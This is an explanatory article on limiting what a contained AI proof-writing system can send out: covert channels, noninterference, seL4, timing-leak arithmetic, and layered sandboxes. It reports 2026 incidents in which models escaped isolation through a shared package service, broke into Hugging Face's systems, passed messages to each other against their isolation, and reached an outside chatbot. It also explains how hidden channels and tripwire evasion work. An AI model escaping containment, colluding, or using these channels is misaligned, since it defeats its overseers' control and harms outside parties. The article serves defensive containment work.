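# Limiting what a contained AI research system can send out while it writes and reviews proofs

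## What is a contained AI research system, and why limit what leaves it?

A contained AI research system is one or more AI models doing research inside an environment built to limit what they can send out or affect. The models can work on a problem for days, but they cannot browse the internet, publish what they find or write to anyone they choose. Computer scientists studied an early version of the idea in the 1970s, when they worried that a borrowed program might leak its user's data. By 2026, AI companies were isolating their own research models and had to report that the isolation sometimes failed.

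Running the models is only useful if some of what they do becomes visible outside. An outbound channel is any route by which something the AI does can affect what people or machines outside observe. Network connections and files that an engineer copies onto a drive are obvious examples. The time the system takes to answer a question is a less obvious one, because a program that can answer early or late can use the timing to send a message. Security researchers call a route like this, which was not designed to carry messages, a covert channel.

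Mathematical proof is probably the easiest case for containment. To judge an AI's proposal for a new drug, an outsider needs a lot of supporting material and some trust in how the AI produced it. To judge a machine-checkable proof, they need much less of either, so very little has to leave the environment, and one can ask fairly precisely how little.

### A system that writes and checks proofs

Suppose that a mathematician outside a closed computing cluster wants to know whether a conjecture is true. Inside the cluster some AI models write proofs and other models review them. The mathematician sends in the conjecture as a line of code. For a very simple theorem, the line might look like this:

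```
theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

This line means that for every whole number n, there is a prime number p larger than n. It is the specification, the exact formal statement that a proof is supposed to establish.

Euclid's argument shows that for any whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and let p be the smallest divisor of the result other than 1. Then p is prime, since any smaller factor of p other than 1 would also divide the result. And p is larger than n, since otherwise p would divide both the product and the product plus 1, and so would divide 1. A human reader fills the small gaps in this argument without noticing them. The author of a formal proof leaves no such gaps and writes in a precise language so that a program can check every step.

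The language in this example is Lean, which mathematicians and software engineers both use. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, and the core of Lean's checker is a small piece of code called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. This matters for containment because the kernel applies the same rules whether a proof came from a famous mathematician or from an AI that is trying to deceive its operators.

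The checker cannot detect whether the specification was the right one. If the mathematician had left out "n < p", the checker would accept a proof that picks p = 2 every time, and the result would be correct but worthless. The reviewing models in the example look for such faults and for other problems the checker's rules don't cover, such as an English summary that doesn't match the formal proof.

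Everything then goes to the release gate, the single point where people or software approve or refuse it before it leaves the environment. They might release the full proof, a summary, only the word "proved", or nothing.

### AI-written proofs by late 2026

The example is less hypothetical than it would have been a year or two earlier. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper, and Alpöge described it as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" in a post quoted in Business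 Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

A day later the communities around Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, goes through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed nine days earlier for any proof "checked in Lean". The questions are whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean itself.

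The first question had an unusually good answer because the specification existed before this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, written as part of work on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

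None of this required anyone to understand the argument. A contained system would rely on that property, although Alpöge's release was not contained, since it made the whole library public.

The result was one of many. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI solved hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November 2026, including the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, which an OpenAI model proved in October. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich on the pace of an earlier project to formalise the prime number theorem, which mathematicians had long since proved on paper. He describes software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteering to settle one step at a time.

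### Four reasons to limit what leaves

There are four separate reasons to limit what such a system can send out, and a limit that addresses one often does nothing about another.

An AI that can reach outside machines may, for instance, take them over or copy itself to them, even without ill will. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) imagine an AI with general, human-level ability that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in such games that let them run their own code, which they can use to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game's score field can hold. If the software around the game stores scores in a larger field, the AI could get a higher score by going outside the game, and the same search for bugs would lead it to the host computer. These later steps are conjecture, but they are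 the same kind of step that human players took. The natural defence is to restrict connections and permissions. The meaning of the AI's text hardly matters to this risk, so long as no outside machine executes the text or has a bug that reading it could trigger.

Disconnecting an AI from the network does not protect the people who read its output. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, although they had money to gain by refusing. Others later repeated the result. This is weak evidence about any particular model, because both players were human, some gatekeepers held firm, and Yudkowsky never published the conversations. But it does show that a gatekeeper's firm intention to refuse is not much of a safeguard by itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle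 AI* warns of other dangers with confined AIs that can only answer questions: humans could still walk into traps or come to depend on the answers. It nevertheless judges such AIs strictly safer than unconfined ones. It helps to limit who reads the output and how much free prose it contains. Formal proofs have an advantage because their first reader is a program, which arguments cannot persuade.

A correct result may itself be dangerous. Suppose the writing models find a fast method for factoring large numbers into primes and prove that it works. Much of the world's encryption depends on the difficulty of that problem, so publication would expose a great deal of private data before engineers could replace the encryption, even though the AI had attacked no machine and manipulated nobody. A proof checker cannot catch this danger because it only tests whether the proof is correct. Somebody has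 to judge the danger from the subject matter, preferably before the models start work, because people who learned only that a fast method exists would know that the search is worthwhile. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks as the threats from inside a container. They do not list dangerous knowledge, perhaps because it does not require the AI to do anything wrong.

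Finally, the system may leak something that was in the environment from the start, such as a password, unpublished data, or the model's own weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without containment. For this kind of leak, the quantity of output matters more than its meaning. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each occupies 16 trillion bits, so a complete copy would take about 44,000 years to pass through a gate that allows a million bits a day. A 256-bit cryptographic key would fit in one line of a proof. A cap on volume therefore protects weights well but does almost nothing to protect keys, which operators should keep out of the environment.

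### The confinement problem

Concern about leaked data came first. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service could harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the service's owner. Lampson thought the leak was more insidious, because bad work produces wrong answers that the customer can notice, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

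Lampson's examples of leaks range from crude to subtle. The service might write the data to a file that the service's owner can read later, or send the owner a message. It might encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It might also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage that the service can write and outsiders can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine.

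A confined program cannot leak anything if it keeps no memory between uses and never calls another program. Lampson called this total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, since even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. The workable version lets the program call software that the customer trusts, and confines any other software it calls. In current terms, the trusted software belongs to the trusted part of the system, meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for the containment to hold. This part has to block every channel through which information could leak, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

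Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels. The customer decides in advance what goes into the channel, for instance by fixing the amount of the bill, and the operating system enforces that choice. If enforcement would take too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry.

The rule against memory would hamper AI models that write proofs, because mathematicians build on earlier results and an AI presumably has to do the same. Masking works for response times, since the operators can release every answer at a fixed hour. It cannot work for the proof itself, because anyone who could determine the text in advance would not need the system. For the proof, only the bound on capacity is left. In Lampson's original problem, the service may tell its caller anything, because the caller already owns the data.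 But if an AI's output might manipulate its readers, the caller needs protection too.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy restated the problem for AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). Two years earlier, the philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that people should first develop advanced AI in a "leakproof" setting, and Yampolskiy wanted to make that requirement precise. He defined the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. This definition is stricter than Lampson's because it covers information going in as well as out, and because it requires permission for each exchange, whichever channel carries it. An approved proof that passes through the release gate with a second message hidden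 inside it therefore counts as a breach.

### Every useful output is a channel

A system that sends out nothing fully meets Yampolskiy's definition but is useless. An answer is useful to the people outside only if they could not have predicted it, and such an answer carries information that the AI helped choose. Operators can therefore narrow the channel, but they cannot learn anything from the system if they close it.

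In 2016, Babcock and colleagues wrote that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would severely reduce its usefulness and make it harder to study. They called such measures heavy containment. Light measures take developers about as much effort as adopting a software library, and medium ones bring noticeable compromises. They expected developers at the time to adopt only light measures, but doubted that these would be enough for an AI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself.

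The trade-off is unusually stark for proofs. At an assumed forty characters a line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof come to more than five billion bits, while the verdict that the hypothesis is true takes one. That bit alone would have been valuable, since a large body of published mathematics holds only if the hypothesis does. But it would not have given mathematicians the ideas behind the proof, which many of them value more than the verdict. When the Associated Press asked Kontorovich about the published code for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, he accepted what the computer had found, but on whether that amounted to understanding he said, "Not yet. [...] But I have to do the work." If only the one bit had been released, he would have had no proof to study, and everyone outside would have had to take the operators' word that the checker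 had run at all.

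## Which routes out must be limited, and how is leakage measured?

Releasing a single bit achieves little if the models can also reach a mail server. Before operators decide how much an answer may contain, they need a list of every other route by which the models' behaviour could affect somebody outside. For the example system, in which some models write proofs and others review them, the list looks roughly like this:

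| Route | How it could carry something out | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | A model contacts an outside machine | No path to outside machines, whether direct or through a relay |
| Shared internal services, such as login or software downloads | A service with outside access passes on a model's request | Services that the models can reach have no outside access of their own |
| Links between models | A writing model and a reviewing model agree to pass a bad proof | Models exchange only recorded messages, over links that the operators chose |
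| Logs and metrics | Text in an error message reaches an engineer's screen | Software outside the models' control writes the logs, and operators treat them as output |
| Approved outputs | The choice among many valid proofs spells out a message | Everything passes the release gate, in a fixed format and under a size limit |
| Human readers | Text persuades a reader to do something | Few readers, little free prose, and no reader who can loosen the limits alone |
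| Timing | The moment at which an answer appears carries a message | The operators fix release times in advance |
| Shared or radiating hardware | Another program or a nearby receiver measures load, heat or radio emissions | Separate machines, fixed shares where machines must be shared, and physical distance or shielding |

One leak may use several of these routes. For example, a model could write something to a log that a shared service then forwards over the network.

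Shared services and logs are easy to overlook as routes out because engineers need them to run the system. After some of its research models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the models' connections but kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models had already exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels during the July incident.

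People also read the logs. Babcock and colleagues thought that once an untrusted AI passes some level of ability, people should no longer hold two-way conversations with it, and that past a higher level they should handle even its log files and metrics with great care.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists define a closed route exactly, using a property called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer as a machine that accepts commands from its users and shows each of them output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the other group sees.

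To apply it to the example, treat the AI models as one group of users and the mathematician as the other. Take any history of commands, which may contain commands from both. Delete the models' commands and run the shortened history. The mathematician must see the same output as before:

```
output(history) = output(history without the models' commands)
```

This condition is demanding because the equation must hold for every possible history. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of commands that create, change or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with a given user, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system must report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done. An error message such as "name already taken" would break this rule by revealing that the file exists.

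Strict noninterference would also forbid the answer itself, since without the models' commands there would be no proof. A contained research system therefore needs an exception. Let x be the mathematician's question, and let a and b be any two courses of action that the models might take in response. The requirement becomes:

```
if answer(x, a) = answer(x, b), then observed(x, a) = observed(x, b)
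```

Here "answer" means what the release gate lets through, and "observed" means everything that people and machines outside can detect, including when they detect it. Suppose the models find Euclid's argument within a minute in one run and then sit idle, but need twenty hours in another. If the gate releases the word "proved" in both cases, the mathematician's screen, the electricity meter and the computing bill should look the same for both runs.

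An operator could allow the exception by declaring the release gate a trusted process, exempt from the rule. Goguen and Meseguer considered such exemptions unnecessarily dangerous and preferred to state precisely what each part of a system may do to the others. That seems right for a release gate, because engineers can check a gate much more easily if it may send only "proved" or nothing than if it may send anything. The 1982 definition also allows a policy to let the models influence the gate, and the gate influence the mathematician, while forbidding the models from influencing the mathematician directly.

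The definition covers only the outputs that the analyst lists as observable to outsiders. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system sends its users, and they do not model what users learn in other ways. If an analyst leaves the electricity meter off the list, a system can satisfy the equation and still leak information through the meter. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude secrets that somebody infers from authorised information, so a reader who works out something dangerous from an approved theorem has not violated noninterference.

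### What the seL4 proof covers

Researchers have proved a form of noninterference for seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) that can divide a computer into partitions and control what passes between them. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a chosen policy about which partitions may send information to which others. The work took about 51 person-months, on top of the roughly 25 person-years spent on an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness.

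The assumptions about the attacker suit a contained AI well. Murray and colleagues assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the policy, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code. Even then, no information passes through storage channels in violation of the policy. A storage channel is any place that one partition can affect and another can read, such as memory, processor registers or the kernel's own data.

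The attempt to prove this uncovered potential channels that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference might have been able to detect whether another partition still held one. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference where no partition can reach it. The seL4 result suggests that a nearly complete list of storage channels is possible for a kernel small enough to verify line by line, although Lampson had doubted that a complete list of channels was feasible.

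Murray and colleagues state that their proof assumes the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly. They also assume a single processor and forbid devices from reading or writing memory directly. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the theorem might still hold while the registers leaked information.

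The proof's largest gap is timing, which it barely covers, and the 2013 version had known timing channels. A partition could overrun its time slice by making a request to the kernel just before the slice ended, and partitions could affect one another's speed through shared caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Ten years later there was still no proof that seL4 was free of timing channels (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, 2023).

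These assumptions fail for the cluster that runs the AI models, which has many processors and relies on devices with direct access to memory. They are much more plausible for a release gate on its own small computer. The gate is probably the best place to use a verified kernel in a contained research system, since it is the part that most needs to work correctly.

### Measuring a leak that remains

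Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can expect is to reduce their capacity to a level that suits the risk. Closing a channel completely can also waste resources. Gligor (1993) gives the example of memory in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government guide. If operators divide memory permanently between programs, no program can signal by using it up, but some of it may sit idle while other programs run short, which Gligor treats as a real obstacle in some systems.

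Once some leakage is unavoidable, its size matters. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that a sender could transmit through a channel in time t. The capacity is then

```
C = log₂ N(t) / t,   as t becomes very large
```

For example, a channel that can carry one of 1,024 distinguishable messages every second has a capacity of 10 bits per second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Gligor analyzes two channels in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, on a personal computer of the time. In the first, the sender either fills a shared table of file records or leaves room in it, and the receiver learns which by trying to open a file. This channel could carry about 48 bits per second. The second depends on whether a directory is empty, and it could carry only about half a bit per second because its operations were far slower. The two rates differed by a factor of more than 90 on the same machine, which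 is a good reason to measure each channel rather than rely on a general impression of the system.

Such calculations assume that the channel has no noise, that no other programs interfere, and that sender and receiver need no time to synchronise. These assumptions overstate what most real programs would achieve, but they are appropriate for a contained AI because nobody can say in advance how well it would use a channel. Several channels can also work in parallel, so capping each one separately may permit a much larger total leak.

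The guide sets out thresholds that accompanied the US Defense Department's standard for trusted computer systems:

- Eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible.
- Where elimination is impossible, reduce the capacity to 1 bit per second or less if that can be done.
- Use auditing, meaning records that can reveal use of the channel, to deter the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second.
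- Ignore channels below 0.1 bits per second.

Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies these numbers and gives two examples to show why they cannot suit every system. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, far above the thresholds, would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which Gligor considers negligible. In the second, a system holds a 64-bit encryption key that is valid for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

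The same arithmetic applies to the secrets in an AI cluster. At 0.1 bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in 43 minutes, so the old thresholds are too loose to protect keys, although they are strict enough for model weights. CSF Tools' *SC-31* records that the current US catalogue of security controls still calls for an estimate of each covert channel's maximum bandwidth, which seems sounder than relying on a single threshold.

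Auditing is a weaker remedy than a cap. An audit trail may show that somebody used a channel, but Gligor points out that it generally cannot reveal what they sent, because the sender can encrypt the message first. An auditor also usually cannot tell a message from noise.

### One answer a day

In a simple case, operators can calculate exactly how much information the timing of an answer can carry. Suppose at noon each day the release gate either sends the word "proved" or stays silent. An observer sees one of two outcomes, so the system conveys at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit per day.

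Now suppose the system can choose the minute at which "proved" appears. A day has 1,440 minutes, and silence is still possible, so there are 1,441 outcomes. The system can therefore convey log₂ 1,441, or about 10.5 bits per day. The mathematician still sees the same word, so the extra 9.5 bits come entirely from its timing. The last column below shows how long the system would need to send a 256-bit key under various rules.

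| When "proved" may appear | Possible outcomes | Maximum conveyed | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any second | 86,401 a day | 16.4 bits a day | 16 days |
| At any minute | 1,441 a day | 10.5 bits a day | 25 days |
| On any hour | 25 a day | 4.6 bits a day | 56 days |
| At noon each day | 2 a day | 1 bit a day | 256 days |
| At noon on Mondays | 2 a week | 1 bit a week | about 5 years |

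These are upper limits. If the system behaves honestly and people outside expect a success on one day in a hundred, the daily report conveys about 0.08 bits on average. To convey the full bit, the models would have to choose which days to report a success, for example by holding back a proof they had already found, and reporting at a fixed hour does not prevent this.

Even the choice of minute can carry only 0.00012 bits per second, about 800 times below the 1993 guide's threshold for ignoring a channel, but that is enough to leak a key in less than a month. For a system that runs for months, it makes more sense to cap the total number of bits that can leave during a secret's lifetime, and to replace each secret before that total reaches its length.

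Operators could also blur the timing. Gligor describes "fuzzy time", in which a system randomises the relation between real time and the time that programs see. This slowed one computer by 5–6%. Another method adds dummy programs that disturb a channel at random, which can remove up to about 75% of its capacity. But even if operators removed 75% of what the models could send by choosing the minute of release, a key would still leak in about 98 days. A fixed daily release limits the leak more and delays the mathematician by at most a day, which hardly matters for a problem that has been open for years. It works only if the gate has its own clock and holds finished answers where the models cannot hurry or delay them.

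### Shared hardware

A release schedule does not limit what the models can leak to programs that share their machine and can measure its load. If the models drew memory from a common pool, and another program could distinguish four levels of free memory once a second, the models could send it log₂ 4 = 2 bits per second. If each program had a fixed share of memory instead, the other program would always detect the same level, and the rate would be log₂ 1 = 0. The seL4 kernel similarly separates partitions by giving each one processor time in slices of fixed length and in a fixed order, so the choice of which partition runs next reveals nothing about what the others are doing.

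Some parts of a processor are harder to divide. Caches and similar components use what ran recently to speed up programs, so one program's speed can depend on another's activity. *Time Protection* (2018) found that the operating systems of its day could not prevent such leaks, and proposed that they protect time as they already protect memory. Buckley and colleagues set out two remedies. The operating system can divide a component permanently between programs, or it can reset the component to a standard state before the next program runs. How long a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did, so, as with the noon release but over tiny fractions of a second, the system also has to wait until the longest possible reset would have finished.

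The remedies depend on hardware support. Tests of an early version on mainstream processors showed that the operating system could not reset some of the processors' internal state. Other researchers later added a suitable reset instruction to an open-source processor core. The instruction removed every timing channel of this type that they knew of on that core and increased chip area by 0.4%. Buckley and colleagues then developed a mathematical framework that links such hardware to the seL4 proofs. The framework covers only a single core and partitions that do not communicate, and its integration with the existing proofs was unfinished.

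An AI cluster is far from meeting those conditions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reported tests in which separate virtual machines, software environments that each behave like an independent computer, could signal to one another through shared hardware. A virtual machine is therefore not a good enough boundary by itself between models that must not communicate. Operators can give each side its own physical machines, so that the two sides share no caches or memory. This leaves equipment idle whenever one side has nothing to do, but the waste is small for a release gate or a final checker, which needs little computing power compared with the models.

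Separate machines can still affect each other physically. A computer's temperature, power draw, radio emissions and sound all vary with its work. Buckley and colleagues leave these signals out because an observer generally has to be nearby to detect them. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI could adjust its computation to send radio signals to outside observers, and that shielding against this existed but was used mainly by the military. Distance and control over who enters the building are probably enough for most proof work, provided no instrument inside, such as a networked power meter, sends its readings out.

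### The 2016 container requirements

Babcock and colleagues also drew up six requirements for any environment that contains an advanced AI:

- It should block unintended inputs and outputs.
- It should protect logs and debugging information from the AI.
- It should support reliable tripwires, automatic checks that can stop the system or alert its developers.
- It should make runs reproducible.
- It should allow a secure reset of the hardware.
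- It should stop separate tests from communicating.

They thought no software available at the time met all six requirements. An air gap would not meet all six either, because it reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware from the AI inside.

Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that unintended channels must be blocked, including fairly obscure ones such as deleted files that remain readable in a disk's free space. That demand still holds. Their demand for a secure reset does too, especially the rule that an AI should never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices. But they also wanted to prevent an AI from storing anything between tests, which does not suit a system that builds on its own lemmas. A reasonable compromise is to keep proofs that the checker has accepted and wipe everything else, although those proofs could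 contain messages to later models.

Isolation between tests now looks more important, and harder to achieve, than it did in the 2016 paper, which was concerned with experiments that happen to run at the same time. In a proof system, the reviewing models are useful partly because they judge the writing models' work independently, so a hidden link between them could defeat the review. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models continually try to communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

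Babcock and colleagues wanted an AI to have no control over, or awareness of, the records that its operation produces. This requirement needs revision because current language models write out much of their reasoning as text. That text is one of the most useful records operators have, but the model determines what it contains. OpenAI observes that a model whose written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one whose reasoning omits it. Operators can use separate software to record every action and can prevent later changes to the record, but they cannot make the written reasoning independent of the model that produces it.

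Tripwires are still worth using. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI added checks for models trying to collaborate after its agents found ways to communicate through shared hardware. The 2016 paper also recommended that an AI be unable to inspect its tripwires in detail. That is harder now because a model trained on much of the internet has probably learned about the common kinds of monitoring, though operators can still hide the details of the tripwires they use.

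Runs of large models are hard to reproduce exactly, because parallel calculations can finish in a different order and round differently each time. This makes a suspected leak harder to investigate, since an engineer who cannot replay a run exactly will find it hard to tell whether a strange delay came from the model or the machine. It hardly affects judging a proof, because anyone with the proof file can repeat the check without repeating the search.

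The six requirements are much less detailed about outputs that the operators intend to release. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI could hide messages in images, or use images to attack the software that opens them, but they leave developers to decide whom the AI may communicate with and how. A container could therefore meet all six requirements and still release a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read.

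## How is the network route closed, and has isolation held?

A model can do more damage through the network than through any other route out, because many outside machines will carry out requests from anyone who can reach them. Operators close this route with several nested barriers, because engineers keep finding flaws in every kind of barrier.

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI published four main posts about its barriers. Its models broke through one version in July and got past an improved version in September, so readers can compare how the barriers were designed with how they performed.

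### From the sandbox to the edge of the cluster

A language model only produces text, which has no effect until other software acts on it. The innermost barrier is the sandbox, an environment where code runs with limited access to other systems. When a writing model in the example system drafts a Lean file, a sandbox compiles it and returns any error messages. The code inside can use the files and memory that the operators gave it and should be able to reach nothing else.

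Many sandboxes are containers, groups of programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and prevent ordinary accidents, such as a script deleting somebody else's files. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, which operators have to trust. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as the seL4 kernel. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a Linux specialist says "Containers don't contain" and blames flaws in the kernel.

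A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel controls only a simulated computer, and it must still break the hypervisor, the program that divides the real machine among the simulated ones. Operators then have to trust the hypervisor and the processor. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* describes a talk in which Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued for microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, over containers. He wanted protection against unintentional attacks as well as deliberate ones, because a model might try to seize full control of a machine in an overzealous attempt to help.

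The next barrier is the cluster perimeter, where firewalls block any outside connection that operators have not explicitly allowed. Code that has escaped its virtual machine may control a real computer, but that computer should still have no path to the internet. Operators must trust the firewall's settings and every service allowed to connect across the perimeter. OpenAI uses all three barriers and cuts its whole research cluster off from the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) adds that the company checks identities, filters traffic and divides the network into segments.

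Using several barriers helps only if they fail independently. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) adopts the rule that a single compromise, of a model's workload or of a supporting service, must not by itself open the internet or other internal networks. Suppose that each of two barriers has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the models can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the flaw would instead be in a login service that both barriers rely on, the chance is about 1 in 100.

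Even independent barriers offer less protection than this calculation suggests, because a model with days to work can look for a flaw in the first and then start on the second, so the rule is a minimum. In October, OpenAI stated a more ambitious aim, quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), that the boundary should hold even when agents (models that act through software tools) make sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it.

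The August post also extends the stronger isolation to software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output. In a proof system, this would cover the program that compiles Lean files and probably the viewer engineers use to read the logs.

### A local copy of the web

Research models are often given a network connection because they need web pages or software packages. OpenAI replaced the live web with a large collection of saved and indexed pages, which it calls an offline world. Engadget reports that the models keep their browsers and coding environments but can communicate only with authorised agents. For the example system, the equivalent would be a fixed copy of Lean and Mathlib, plus a library of mathematical papers.

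Such a copy prevents outside requests only if it never fetches anything. Many servers keep copies of popular pages and download the others on request. A server like this would pass the models' requests to the outside, and a request can contain a message. A safe copy returns "not found" for any page it doesn't have. The models can add missing papers to a list, and a person can decide whether to import them. That list is also an output, so it should go through the release gate.

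The models should also not be able to write to the copy, or they could leave notes in it for one another. Operators have to trust the software that serves the pages and the process that adds new ones. According to The Indian Express, guidelines OpenAI published in late September recommend attack tests on every service a model could access during training, including the web cache.

OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Proof work probably loses even less without it. If staff updated Mathlib once a month, the models might waste some time proving a lemma that others had just added, and a finished proof might need small repairs to compile with the latest version.

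### The failures of July and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had not given the models internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet to download them. The models got out through this service, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

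The models also used the package service to pass messages to one another, although most of them were supposed to work alone. OpenAI's engineers had put a lot of work into the sandbox, but according to The Stack, nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable link across the perimeter.

An OpenAI team had already seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had monitoring software that would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running on these tests.

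Afterwards OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and paused part of its training for two weeks in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Diario TI, citing Reuters.

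OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the July incident. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes, and has since expanded the training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. A system that works on open conjectures gives its models seemingly impossible tasks all the time, and some of the conjectures will be false. It seems wise to set a fixed budget for each problem and to accept "no proof found" as a proper result.

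The second failure came on September 20, when a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's models were already using the offline copy of the web. According to Diario TI, the model was trying to identify the author of a blog post and looked for another way to find out after the search tool returned nothing useful. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It added blocks at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

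The July models were taking a hacking test and used previously unknown flaws. In September, a wrong setting and an ordinary research question were enough to break isolation. Operators of a proof system therefore cannot assume that isolation will hold because their models only do mathematics. Two failures in about ten weeks, the second at a company that had just made containment a priority, also suggest that operators should plan for what happens after a breach.

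Anthropic's models also took unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to the US government. On October 9, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* places this two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy.

### Attacks by OpenAI's own models

During the September pause, OpenAI assembled teams of agents from the models best at hacking and told them to find weaknesses in its research environments. The agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and could read its code and configuration. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing an internal boundary and passing information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words), according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables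 live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Some agents escaped from virtual machines, signalled through shared hardware, and found flaws in almost every remaining outside connection. OpenAI fixed the flaws or tightened the restrictions around them, and reported them to the software's makers. In a summary reprinted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors.

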